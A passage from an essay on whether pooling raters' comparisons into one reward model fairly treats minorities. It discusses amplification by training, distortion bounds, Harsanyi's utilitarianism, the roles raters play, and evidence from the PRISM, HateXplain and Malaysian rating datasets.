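A response that 60% of raters prefer therefore appears 60% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, its odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1, so it appears about 98% of the time. When β is 0.01, a response that only 51% of raters prefer appears about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that training vastly overrepresents the majority.

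Suppose again that the admissions chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. With a gap of −0.34, it would mention the grant about 42% of the time at a β of 1 and about 3% at 0.1. With perfectly consistent raters and a gap of −1.39, it would do so 20% of the time at a β of 1 and about once in a million answers at 0.1.

So pooling scores does not by itself deprive a minority of influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features, that the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, and that it chooses between two options with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores. They prove that the model's average effect on each person's welfare is then the same as if it picked a rater at random for each query and gave the answer that rater would choose. Under that random procedure, a 40% minority would get its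 way 40% of the time. Most of the damage to minorities in these examples comes from the next step, when training pushes the policy towards the higher score.

The starting model also matters because training multiplies its probabilities, and no rater voted on it. Suppose it gives the first response 99% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the second. With β at 1, the trained policy still gives the first response about 98% of the time, despite the majority's preference. In the extreme case, a response that the starting model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however many raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and reports finding it in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

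How much this amplification harms a person depends on how often she is in the minority. If different people lose on different prompts, a policy that always follows the majority may suit nearly everyone most of the time. If the same people lose on every prompt, a small β takes away the share of answers they would have had under a larger β. Amplification therefore matters a great deal to the compensation reading, which concerns whether the losers get anything back.

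### How far the result can fall below the best average

Gölz and colleagues measure how much pooling can reduce average utility. They give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that she answers according to her own Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies the difference in utility by a number s. A larger s makes her answers more consistent. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, for whichever population makes this ratio largest, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

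Some distortion is unavoidable. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a small minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at some tiny amount. The group sizes are balanced so that every pair of responses splits raters 50-50. The special response is then much better on average than any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. If raters choose their worst response over their best in 1% of comparisons, s is about 4.6. At that value, with one comparison per rater and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34.

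When nothing holds the policy close to its starting point, the standard method's distortion is above that minimum but at most the square of it, which is about 5.5 in the example. A pooled reward model would therefore achieve at least 18% of the best average utility. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even though the method never measures utility.

With a limit on how far the policy may drift, the guarantee disappears and the distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a three-response construction that also works with simple numbers. Suppose 95% of raters value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 5% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. With s at 4.6, a beats c in 4.8% of comparisons and b beats c in 5.9%, mostly because of the 5% who value b. If raters almost always see a and b paired with c, b gets a higher score than a, although 68% would choose a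 over b if asked directly. If the starting model almost never writes c and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training can only move probability between a and b. It moves it to b, which has an average utility of 0.05, against 0.19 for a.

In this case 5% of raters get their way at the expense of the other 95%, so pooling followed by training is not simple majority rule. But the case depends on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. They also show that the distortion has no upper limit if the developer pairs responses in certain correlated ways.

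These are worst cases, and evidence about ordinary ones is more reassuring. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences to data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They then tested a scheme that follows a randomly chosen rater. In their model, pooled training is equivalent to this scheme when raters answer consistently and each carries the same weight on every query. In theory, the scheme can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely and most mildly want the opposite. In the four datasets, it lost only a limited fraction. On kidneys and food donations, people's preferences mostly pointed in the same direction but differed in strength.

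However, the averages don't show that some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off under pooled training than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The same was true of some people under the policy with the highest total utility.

Nash learning, an alternative that trains the policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons instead of raising a score, achieves the minimum distortion of 2.34 in the example. But that guarantee covers only the average over everyone, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to subgroups. A method could come close to the best average while serving low-income students very badly.

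### Counting heads and summing welfare

Some researchers want reward models to add up utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues appeal to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, as does *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which proposes a way to recover average utility. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if it treats people symmetrically. Pooled reward models fail this utilitarian standard whenever the intensity of people's preferences would change the verdict.

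Rawls's objection therefore applies only partly to pooling. He objected to sacrificing a few people for a larger total benefit, but in the grant example a few people lose out and the total is also smaller. The impartial spectator whom Rawls criticised would feel how much the grant mattered to the 20 people and tell the chatbot to mention it. Like the spectator, pooling replaces many people with one set of preferences, but it leaves out the sympathy that was supposed to make the spectator's procedure fair.

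When the stakes are equal, counting heads and summing welfare favour the same one of two responses, so a defender of pooling can use utilitarian arguments for letting the larger group prevail, but those arguments count against her when the stakes differ. She could instead defend pooling as a kind of vote, in which everyone has an equal say regardless of how strongly they feel. Democracies routinely let lukewarm majorities outvote passionate minorities, although they usually protect some interests from the vote. But this defence assumes that raters vote on their own behalf, and many are paid to judge what somebody else would want.

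## Whether a rater's comparison is a claim, evidence or an instruction

A contractor paid to guess what OpenAI's customers want loses nothing when other contractors outvote her, but a low-income student who picks the answer about the Pell Grant loses something when she is outvoted. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons treats both raters' choices the same way.

On any reading, the separateness objection protects people's claims, meaning reasons, based on a person's own interests or standing, for treating her in a certain way. So it applies to pooling only where comparisons express claims or at least give the developer evidence of someone's claims.

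### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, a rater applies the developers' judgment to cases they have no time to review. She should answer as they would, and if they think she got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to her. Coyne finds this role in the InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing contractors.

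A rater who provides evidence tells the developers something they don't already know, so it would be irrational for them to ignore her. Her evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people find a word offensive. In Coyne's main example, a 2022 Anthropic project, researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", didn't screen them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. He also cites DeepMind, which asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice.

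If a rater has authority, her judgment counts because of who she is. It works like an instruction, giving the developers a reason to act that doesn't depend on their being convinced that anything is true. Coyne finds it implausible that a single rater has this authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agree to be bound by their judgments, which would make the group a sort of "mini-legislature". He sees this idea in jury learning, where a developer decides whose judgments count and in what proportion, and in a 2024 training method that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst.

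Each role calls for different raters and a different response when they disagree:

| Role | Who should rate | What a split means | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers do | Some raters misjudged what the developers want | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are mistaken | A majority verdict is usually enough |
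| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | The representatives disagree | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Condorcet's jury theorem is the basis of the case for majority verdicts on facts. If three raters each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such raters, the figure rises to 92%. The theorem doesn't apply if the raters all make the same mistake for the same reason.

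It also doesn't apply to a divided community. If 30% of people find a word offensive, the developers wanted to know that percentage, and a majority verdict discards it. Training with a small β has much the same effect, because it turns a 70-30 split into near-certainty. This misrepresents a community that disagrees, though it may be a sensible way to settle a question of fact.

Majority rule has a different justification when raters have authority. Coyne notes that majority decisions are often thought to bind the people who voted against them, particularly when those people vote on many issues and can expect to be in the majority on some. This argument is much weaker for a group that is always outvoted.

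### How a judgment differs from a claim

None of these roles gives a rater a claim against being outvoted. In the extension role she speaks for the developers, and when she gives evidence she reports on something other than what she herself is owed. Even a representative with authority may vote against her own interests because she thinks a measure is right for everyone. A person's claims don't depend on being asked to rate anything. The student needed to know about the grant before she compared the two answers, and her comparison only made the company aware of that need.

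According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), most comparisons are goodness-of-a-kind judgments, which concern how good something is as a thing of its type, rather than expressions of what the rater wants. Developers typically ask raters how well a response follows instructions, or how harmless it is. Raters can judge this without wanting the response themselves. For example, a vegetarian can tell which of two steak recipes is better without wanting to eat either steak.

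Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish these judgments from welfare preferences, which concern only how well the person's own life goes, and from all-things-considered preferences, which also take in moral and social considerations. They point out that Harsanyi's theorem, the usual argument for adding up utilities, applies most naturally to welfare preferences. The distinction is a problem for both sides of the debate about pooling, because if a comparison doesn't reflect the rater's welfare, outvoting her doesn't sacrifice her interests, and adding up raters' comparisons doesn't measure total welfare.

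Some claims never enter the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and adding up their answers is a reasonable way to estimate how much immediate enjoyment the model would bring. But the copyright holders have the strongest objection, and the developer didn't ask them. No method of combining the users' answers, however fair to the users, can recover an objection that none of them made.

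### Four disagreements

Suppose three nurses check a chatbot's advice about a dose of medicine. Two say the advice is correct, and the third says the dose is ten times too high. If the developer follows the majority, it doesn't sacrifice the third nurse's interests to those of the other two. All three were trying to find the correct dose, and she gains nothing if her answer is the right one. She has nothing to complain about if she is wrong. If she is right, a patient may be seriously harmed, but the patient's complaint is about the dose and would be just as strong if all three nurses had made the same mistake.

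This is why averaging evidence doesn't in itself wrong the people who gave it. The developer can still wrong the third nurse by discounting her word out of prejudice, which philosophers call epistemic injustice. Giving her judgment the same weight as the others' avoids the crudest form of this. But if she is a specialist in the drug and the developer had reason to know it, equal weight is also a mistake, and it will harm patients.

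The student, by contrast, can accept that most users find the grant irrelevant and still lack the information. Overriding a claim leaves someone worse off even when everybody agrees on the facts. That doesn't make it wrong, since claims conflict and some have to give way. But while the developer only had to find out which nurses were right, here it has to justify its decision by comparing the student's loss with what other people would lose under the alternative.

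Suppose raters split over whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Coyne thinks there is no correct answer and no moral need to consult anyone, because the product belongs to its developers, although ratings may help them learn what customers like. This seems slightly too strong, because a daily user who can't stand the cheerfulness does have a complaint, although a slight one. A contractor who never opens the app has none. But users who dislike the neutral tone have an equally slight complaint. Even Scanlon would favor the larger group when burdens are equal, so the developer could defend a majority verdict to each user individually, and could also add a setting that lets users choose the tone.

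A rater who reports that a joke demeans her own group is harder to classify. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, about which raters give evidence. He also notes that the people exposed to a harm are often the only ones who can anticipate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most raters are insensitive to, say, antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority is then less reliable than a single rater. If each rater recognises a demeaning joke only 30% of the time, a majority of eleven independent raters will recognise it about 8% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that chance further.

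Better evidence could solve that problem. The developer might recruit more people from the group, or give their judgments more weight. But the rater is also one of the people the joke demeans, so she has a claim of her own as well as evidence to offer. The majority might agree with her about what the joke does and still prefer it because they find it funny. Then nobody is mistaken about the facts, and the amusement of many people competes with the humiliation of a few, much as the viewers' enjoyment competes with Jones's pain in the Transmitter Room. Each member of the group has a separate claim, though, so one who laughs at the joke can't waive another's objection to it.

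Moral disagreements often involve no personal stake. Someone who marks down a response for defending euthanasia usually thinks the response is wrong whoever reads it, not that it would be bad for her. If moral questions have answers that people can discover, her judgment is evidence, and outvoting her is no worse than outvoting the nurse. Coyne argues that judgments shouldn't be treated as evidence on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. The developers then either decide these questions and take responsibility, or hand the decision to a representative group.

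If developers hand the decision to a group, each member gains a claim to an equal say, based on her standing. The developers violate that claim if they throw out her ballot because she disagrees with them, but not if she loses a fair vote. Coyne applies this reasoning even where a factual answer exists. He would let representatives decide whether a model should state who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer, because refusing raises questions about democratic legitimacy. Some people also have a personal stake in a moral question, such as a terminally ill patient asking about euthanasia, and a vote among healthy people doesn't remove her claim.

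### When one comparison mixes the roles

A natural reply is that raters don't sort their reasons in this way, because a single choice between two responses may reflect accuracy, tone and offence at once. The instructions often add to the confusion. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a contractor may not know whether to apply company policy, her own understanding of the words or the standards of her community. He suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often disagree.

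Raters' judgments could combine evidence with authority, just as a jury's verdict has force both because the jury is likely to be right and because its members were selected at random. But authority can't be combined with extension, because a company can't treat raters as representatives of the public while dismissing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that a company that advertises its trust in raters but keeps control may appear to shift responsibility for any harm onto them.

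The reply that raters only provide evidence defeats the broadest version of the separateness objection, which treats every outvoted comparison as an overridden claim, but it doesn't show that pooling is acceptable. Suppose two raters reject the same response, one because it gets a date wrong and the other because it contains a joke that demeans her. Both comparisons are recorded as the same prompt, preferred response and rejected response, so a developer can't tell from the data whether outvoting these raters is harmless because they only provided evidence.

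Coyne proposes asking separate questions about separate qualities, and choosing and combining raters differently for each. Experts might judge accuracy by majority vote, while a representative panel judges political controversies. He concedes that this costs more and that someone still has to decide how to weigh the results against each other. If a response is accurate but demeaning, the person who sets those weights decides whether the claim prevails. That decision would at least be visible, whereas no one notices it when judgments are pooled.

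### Whether the disagreement belongs to persons

The objection also assumes that someone on the losing side holds the view that lost. Testing this requires data that link each judgment to the person who made it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public collection of such data, gathered from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey, then held several conversations on subjects she chose. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered her opening message, and she rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Many of the 8,011 conversations are about values and controversial topics, where the researchers expected people to disagree.

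The survey's participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and opinions ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour. All of them spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so it didn't represent humanity as a whole.

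Their ratings show that they had opinions about individual answers too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses 29,347 of the opening answers and reports a typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest score in the same conversation. But it is hard to tell from PRISM whether another person would have scored those answers differently because, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) points out, the person who starts a conversation is also the one who rates it. Participants whose scores differed were usually reading different answers to different questions. Kirk and colleagues also caution that scores on a slider are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

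PRISM can show whether a person's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot, as when one participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

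These 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how often raters have no opinion. In the other 80% of pairs, people gave roughly the same score twice. Some raters may also have had an opinion but scored inconsistently because they saw several answers to their opening message side by side, and a greeting may look better next to three poor ones.

The 18.6% of prompts whose majority verdict flipped come from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

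Consistent raters also judged prompts to be more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so a developer who removes inconsistent raters to reduce noise also makes the verdicts stricter. Part of the difference could be an artefact of the scale, because a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Raters' demographics and ideology did little to explain who was inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters wouldn't obviously silence one group. It could still silence individuals with a great deal at stake, such as a student who clicks carelessly but needs money for college as much as a careful one does.

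Views about what a model should be like in general seem to last longer than scores for particular answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, in 2023. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% said the descriptions still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with something they once wrote, especially if it asks for accuracy and politeness, so this is only weak evidence that each person has a distinctive outlook that pooling could override.

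The same study tested whether such an outlook matters in practice. The researchers trained one model on all the PRISM ratings pooled, and another that also learned a short numerical profile of each participant. Participants then talked to these two models and two others without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalised model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After a full conversation, the personalised model scored only about 1.5 points higher out of 100, and the two didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

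Most of what the researchers learned from these ratings was common to many people, including a preference for longer answers. But they used a small model and had only about 45 ratings per person, and a few participants could have gained a lot even though the average gain was 1.5 points. The participants' inconsistency also limits what any method could achieve. When asked both to rate and to rank the same four conversations, they put the same model first only 68.8% of the time.

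Direct disagreement is easier to find where several people judge the same text. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half the posts. For 405 (42.6%) of 950 contested posts in the test set, the workers disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

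To test whether carelessness caused the disagreements, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that workers had highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of workers, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, and some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Those workers had evidently noticed the same things in the post but disagreed about where offence becomes hatred.

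That makes simple misreading an unlikely explanation for much of the disagreement, but it doesn't establish that each worker has a stable standard of her own. With only three workers per post, a 2-1 split can still come from one person's mistake, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no information about the workers' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether members of the groups under attack tended to be outvoted. HateXplain therefore records clear disagreements but almost nothing about the people who disagreed. PRISM describes its participants in detail, but two of them rarely judged the same answer.

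A rater who firmly prefers one answer may lose little when another is chosen if she also finds that one acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts on local topics, with three people assigned to each prompt. The raters marked each response as acceptable or not, rather than picking a favourite. For instance, someone might accept both 1957 and 1963 as the year the country became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority.

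Chua and colleagues interpret this as a hidden consensus that choosing a single winner would destroy. The figure is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were thinking about their answers. Some accepted both a practical answer about using Malay in a private company and one about Malay's place in national identity.

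Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of their 321 judgments, which is the more useful finding for the separateness objection. All but one varied how many or which responses they accepted from prompt to prompt, so they weren't simply approving everything. Twenty people can't represent Malaysia or the people who rate chatbots elsewhere. But if their tolerance is at all common, many outvoted raters get an answer they would have accepted anyway. Others get one they find intolerable, and a forced choice between two responses doesn't distinguish the two groups.

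## The objection to pooled reward models, premise by premise

An outvoted rater may have got a date wrong, or she may have found both answers acceptable, so the separateness objection can't be that pooling wrongs everyone it outvotes. A version that allows for this has four premises:

1. Some comparisons express a person's claim or give the developer evidence of one. Every reading of the objection takes it for granted that people have claims.
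2. A pooled score lets the number of contrary comparisons outweigh that claim. This premise draws on the fungibility reading, because one comparison cancels another and the scores contain no record of who lost or how much.
3. Outweighing a person's claim requires a justification addressed to her, and a larger total on the other side doesn't supply one. This is the justifiability reading. The compensation reading supports it, because the total gives her nothing back.
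4. Current training doesn't supply a justification in any other way. This premise uses the conflation reading, because the usual assumption of one true ranking would justify overruling a single rater who wavers but gives a separate person no reason to accept her loss.

If all four premises are true, pooling fails to respect the person whose claim it outweighs. The first premise concerns only some comparisons, so the case of the student who needs to know about the Pell Grant is enough to establish it. Nobody knows how many other comparisons are like hers, because a comparison alone doesn't include the rater's reasons.

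### When the rater has nothing to lose

One reply to the second premise is that pooling raters' judgments doesn't outweigh anyone's claim. Raters choose the work and are paid for it, and many never use the finished product. A contractor who disagrees with the majority on a comparison gets the same wage as everyone else.

This is right about the contractor, but her consent covers only her own work. She can't consent on behalf of a student who later asks the chatbot how to pay for college. When a company asks contractors what its customers would want, it uses their answers as a guide to the customers' interests, so the customers lose out when a good answer is discarded. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a related point about labels from unrepresentative contractors: a model trained on them follows an implicit rule for combining those contractors' preferences, which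 may not match society's.

But if raters matter because they stand in for others, the premise needs rewording. The pooled score then outweighs evidence of someone's claim, and that evidence may be poor, because a contractor can misjudge what students need. If no contractor has heard of the Pell Grant, the student's complaint is about who did the rating.

The reworded premise is still strong enough for the argument. If a hospital averaged the reports about a patient and so lost the only one that mentioned an allergy, it couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that the nurse who wrote that report wasn't harmed.

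The premise holds for what the chatbot writes, not just for its scores, when β is small enough for the majority's answer to win almost every time.

### Whether a larger total can justify a loss

Harsanyi's theorem, the most rigorous defence of adding up utilities, doesn't treat a society as one large person. It assumes that individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, that society is indifferent whenever every individual is, and that society treats everyone symmetrically.

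A two-person case shows how these conditions lead to a simple sum. Outcome x gives Anna a utility of 1 and Ben 0, outcome y gives Anna 0 and Ben 1, and outcome z gives each of them 0.5.

1. By symmetry, society ranks x and y as equally good.
2. A coin toss between x and y gives Anna and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and z, so society must be indifferent as well.
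3. Under expected utility, a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them.
4. So z is exactly as good as x. Sharing the utility equally is no better than giving it all to Anna.

Someone who cares about distribution can resist the argument at two points. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is better than choosing x because it gives Ben a chance. This means giving up expected utility for society. The awkward consequence is that if the toss favours Anna, a society that valued Ben's chance seems to have the same reason to toss again. The other option is to reject the second step, because although Anna and Ben are indifferent between the toss and z, we know in advance that the toss will leave one of them with nothing and z won't.

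Defenders of the sum can reply that it already includes such concerns. As Manski (2025) points out in *What is the general Welfare?*, economists often assume that people are self-centred, but the concept of utility doesn't require it. If Anna dislikes having everything while Ben has nothing, her utility in x should be lower. But then Ben's protection depends on how much other people mind his situation. Manski also notes that some people want more inequality, and their preferences would enter the sum too.

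The theorem therefore doesn't give Ben a justification he must accept, since he can reasonably reject one of its conditions.

The theorem is also hard to apply to reward models. *The Sign Estimator*, which appeals to Harsanyi, acknowledges that the theorem concerns gambles, whereas its own utilities concern definite outcomes. The theorem measures the strength of a person's preference by the risks she would take to satisfy it. Raters compare two finished texts, and the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of their preferences from how consistently they choose. Adding either measure across people also requires a common unit. Manski quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that adding one individual's utility to another's "seems to make no sense", although Arrow later accepted the utilitarian viewpoint for the sake of analysis.

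In Harsanyi's other defence, people choose behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, so the rule with the highest average utility gives each of them the best expected outcome. Suppose 70 people want one answer, 30 want another, and each gains 1 from getting her way and loses 1 otherwise. Following the majority gives a person behind the veil an expected gain of 0.4. But this argument supports pooling only when people's stakes are roughly equal. Where the minority has much more at stake, as in the financial-aid example, a person behind the veil would choose the minority's answer, even though the majority's answer would get the higher pooled score.

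Rawls also used a veil, but his hid the probabilities, and he argued that people behind it would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. So the verdict depends on what the veil hides. The student can also object that she never faced the gamble. She has always known that her family can't afford college, and a bet she might have accepted in other circumstances doesn't compensate her for her actual loss.

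Manski distinguishes between equal treatment before a draw and equal treatment after it. Jury service, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery gave people equal chances and then treated them differently, and Manski takes them as signs that society will sometimes accept this. But those cases involved a real draw and pooling doesn't, so anyone who knows her own circumstances may also know that she will lose. The veil can still help people think impartially about which rule is fair, but it doesn't show that the loser has already received her share.

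Majority rule over many decisions does better on this point, because someone who loses one decision can still expect to win most of the others. Suppose the chatbot answers 100 prompts, opinion splits 70-30 on each, the stakes are equal, and the people on each side change at random from prompt to prompt. A person can then expect to get her way about 70 times. She could expect 58 if the chatbot followed a randomly chosen person each time, and 50 if it tossed a coin. Majority rule gives every individual the best prospect of the three, so a developer can defend it to each of them without appealing to a total summed across people.

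If the same 30 people are in the minority every time, they get their way on none of the prompts, whereas following a randomly chosen person on each prompt would have given them their way on about 30. There is some evidence of persistent minorities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites studies in which models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated and Western people more closely than those of other groups. This pattern could also come from the models' pretraining text, so it doesn't show that pooling is the cause.

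The comparison with voting has its own limits. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that results about voting need adjusting before they apply to training on human feedback. A voter knows she is voting and on what, whereas a contractor follows a company's instructions, and the reward model extends her answers to prompts no rater has seen. Users who took no part in the rating can't be told they lost a vote in which they had an equal say.

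So the third premise is too strong if it means that the number of people who want an outcome never helps to justify someone else's loss. It does help when losses are small and people take turns losing. The premise is most plausible when the same person keeps losing, or loses something serious, and the only justification is that more people wanted the opposite.

### Bad sums and the objection to summing

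Both of Harsanyi's arguments support average utility, which a pooled reward model usually doesn't compute. Critics of pooling often treat two complaints as one. The first is that pooling adds up gains and losses incorrectly, so it can favour an answer that does less good overall. The second is that even a correct sum can't justify some losses. Suppose 1,000 users each gain 1 from a joke, and five people whom it demeans each lose 100. A correct sum favours the joke by 500, so only the second complaint can count against it.

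Some recent methods try to correct the sum. *The Sign Estimator* changes how the developer fits the scores. Standard fitting penalises a wrong prediction more the more confident it was, whereas the sign estimator ignores confidence and chooses scores that rank the preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible. The paper's central result assumes that people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. Under that assumption, one response wins most comparisons against another exactly when its average utility is higher.

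The paper also explains why the standard method goes wrong, assuming that utilities are linear in a response's features and that the differences between responses follow a bell curve. The fitted score is then a weighted average of raters' preferences, in which raters who waver get more weight than raters who are almost always certain.

The paper's claim that raters with extremely strong preferences end up being ignored is overstated. As a rater's utilities grow, her weight shrinks in proportion, so her influence levels off, as it did for the 20 students in the financial-aid example.

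The repair fails where departures from the average are lopsided. In the paper's introductory example, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by 3 or more. The minority's option has the higher average utility, but the standard method ranks the majority's option first, and the sign estimator would too. Even if people choose as inconsistently as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the majority's option wins at least 51% of comparisons. When there are only two responses, the two methods always rank them the same way, because both put first whichever response wins more comparisons. The sign estimator can do better only when one set of weights has to score many responses.

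Cases with lopsided stakes, where a few people have a great deal to lose and many have a little to gain, also matter most to the separateness objection.

The sign estimator did improve results in a simulation. The researchers took 200 personas based on long surveys of real Americans and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, predict how each would choose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They then tested how well each method recovered the personas' average utility from a sample of these choices. The standard method ranked 11.6% of pairs differently from the average utility, and the sign estimator 8.2%, even though the researchers hadn't made the personas' preferences symmetric. When they exaggerated the differences between personas, the figures rose to 18.2% and 11.2%. But the simulation provides little evidence about people with intense and opposed interests, because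 no real person made these choices and, in the original data, two personas' chances of preferring an answer differed by only about 10 percentage points on average.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* which ways of combining scores make sense at all. They sort people into types, each with its own scoring function, and look for a way to combine the scores that gives the same ranking even if the developer describes the same choices with different scores. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum does this.

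The reason is that scores have no natural zero. Suppose type A scores two responses at 1 and 4, and type B scores them at 5 and 3:

| | First response | Second response | Maximin chooses | The average favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | A: 1, B: 5 | A: 4, B: 3 | Second | Second (3.5 to 3) |
| After adding 10 to A's scores | A: 11, B: 5 | A: 14, B: 3 | First | Second (8.5 to 8) |

Adding 10 to both of A's scores doesn't change any choice A makes, but it reverses the choice under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off group does best. It doesn't change which option has the higher average. Shirali and colleagues conclude that average reward is the natural target, since any other weighted sum would give some people more weight than others.

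This result limits what a developer can learn from comparisons, but it doesn't settle the moral question. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off group needs to know how well off each group is, and comparisons don't contain that information, though a survey of users' incomes might. Averaging also requires a common unit, and the one available here, consistency of choice, is a poor measure of what someone has at stake.

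Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average, but Shirali and colleagues show that a little information about raters helps. Their method needs pairs of comparisons that the same person made. To see why, imagine that a response wins 70% of the time, and that the developer could ask each rater the same question twice:

- If everyone wavers in the same way, a rater picks the response both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
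- If 70% of raters always pick it and 30% never do, a randomly chosen rater picks it both times with probability 0.7.

The difference between these probabilities measures how much people disagree with each other, rather than how much they contradict themselves. In practice, the developer doesn't have to repeat questions. A model can learn how a person's choice on one prompt predicts their choice on another, and use that to estimate the spread of opinion on any question. The training objective then includes a correction for the spread. The developer needs to know only that the same person made both choices, not the person's name.

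The correction is an approximation that works for moderate disagreement. It fails in the financial-aid example, where a few people gain 10 and most lose 1. With the true average as input, the corrected formula gives the helpful answer a −0.16 probability of winning, which is impossible.

An exact method exists, but it needs far more data. Every type of person must judge every pair, and the developer uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Those agreements are enough to recover the sum of the types' differences in score. Suppose one type prefers a to b with odds of 9 to 1, and another prefers b to a with odds of 3 to 1. Both choose a with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and both choose b with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. When they agree, they choose a three times as often as b, because the first type's preference is stronger. The logarithm of 3 is exactly that sum.

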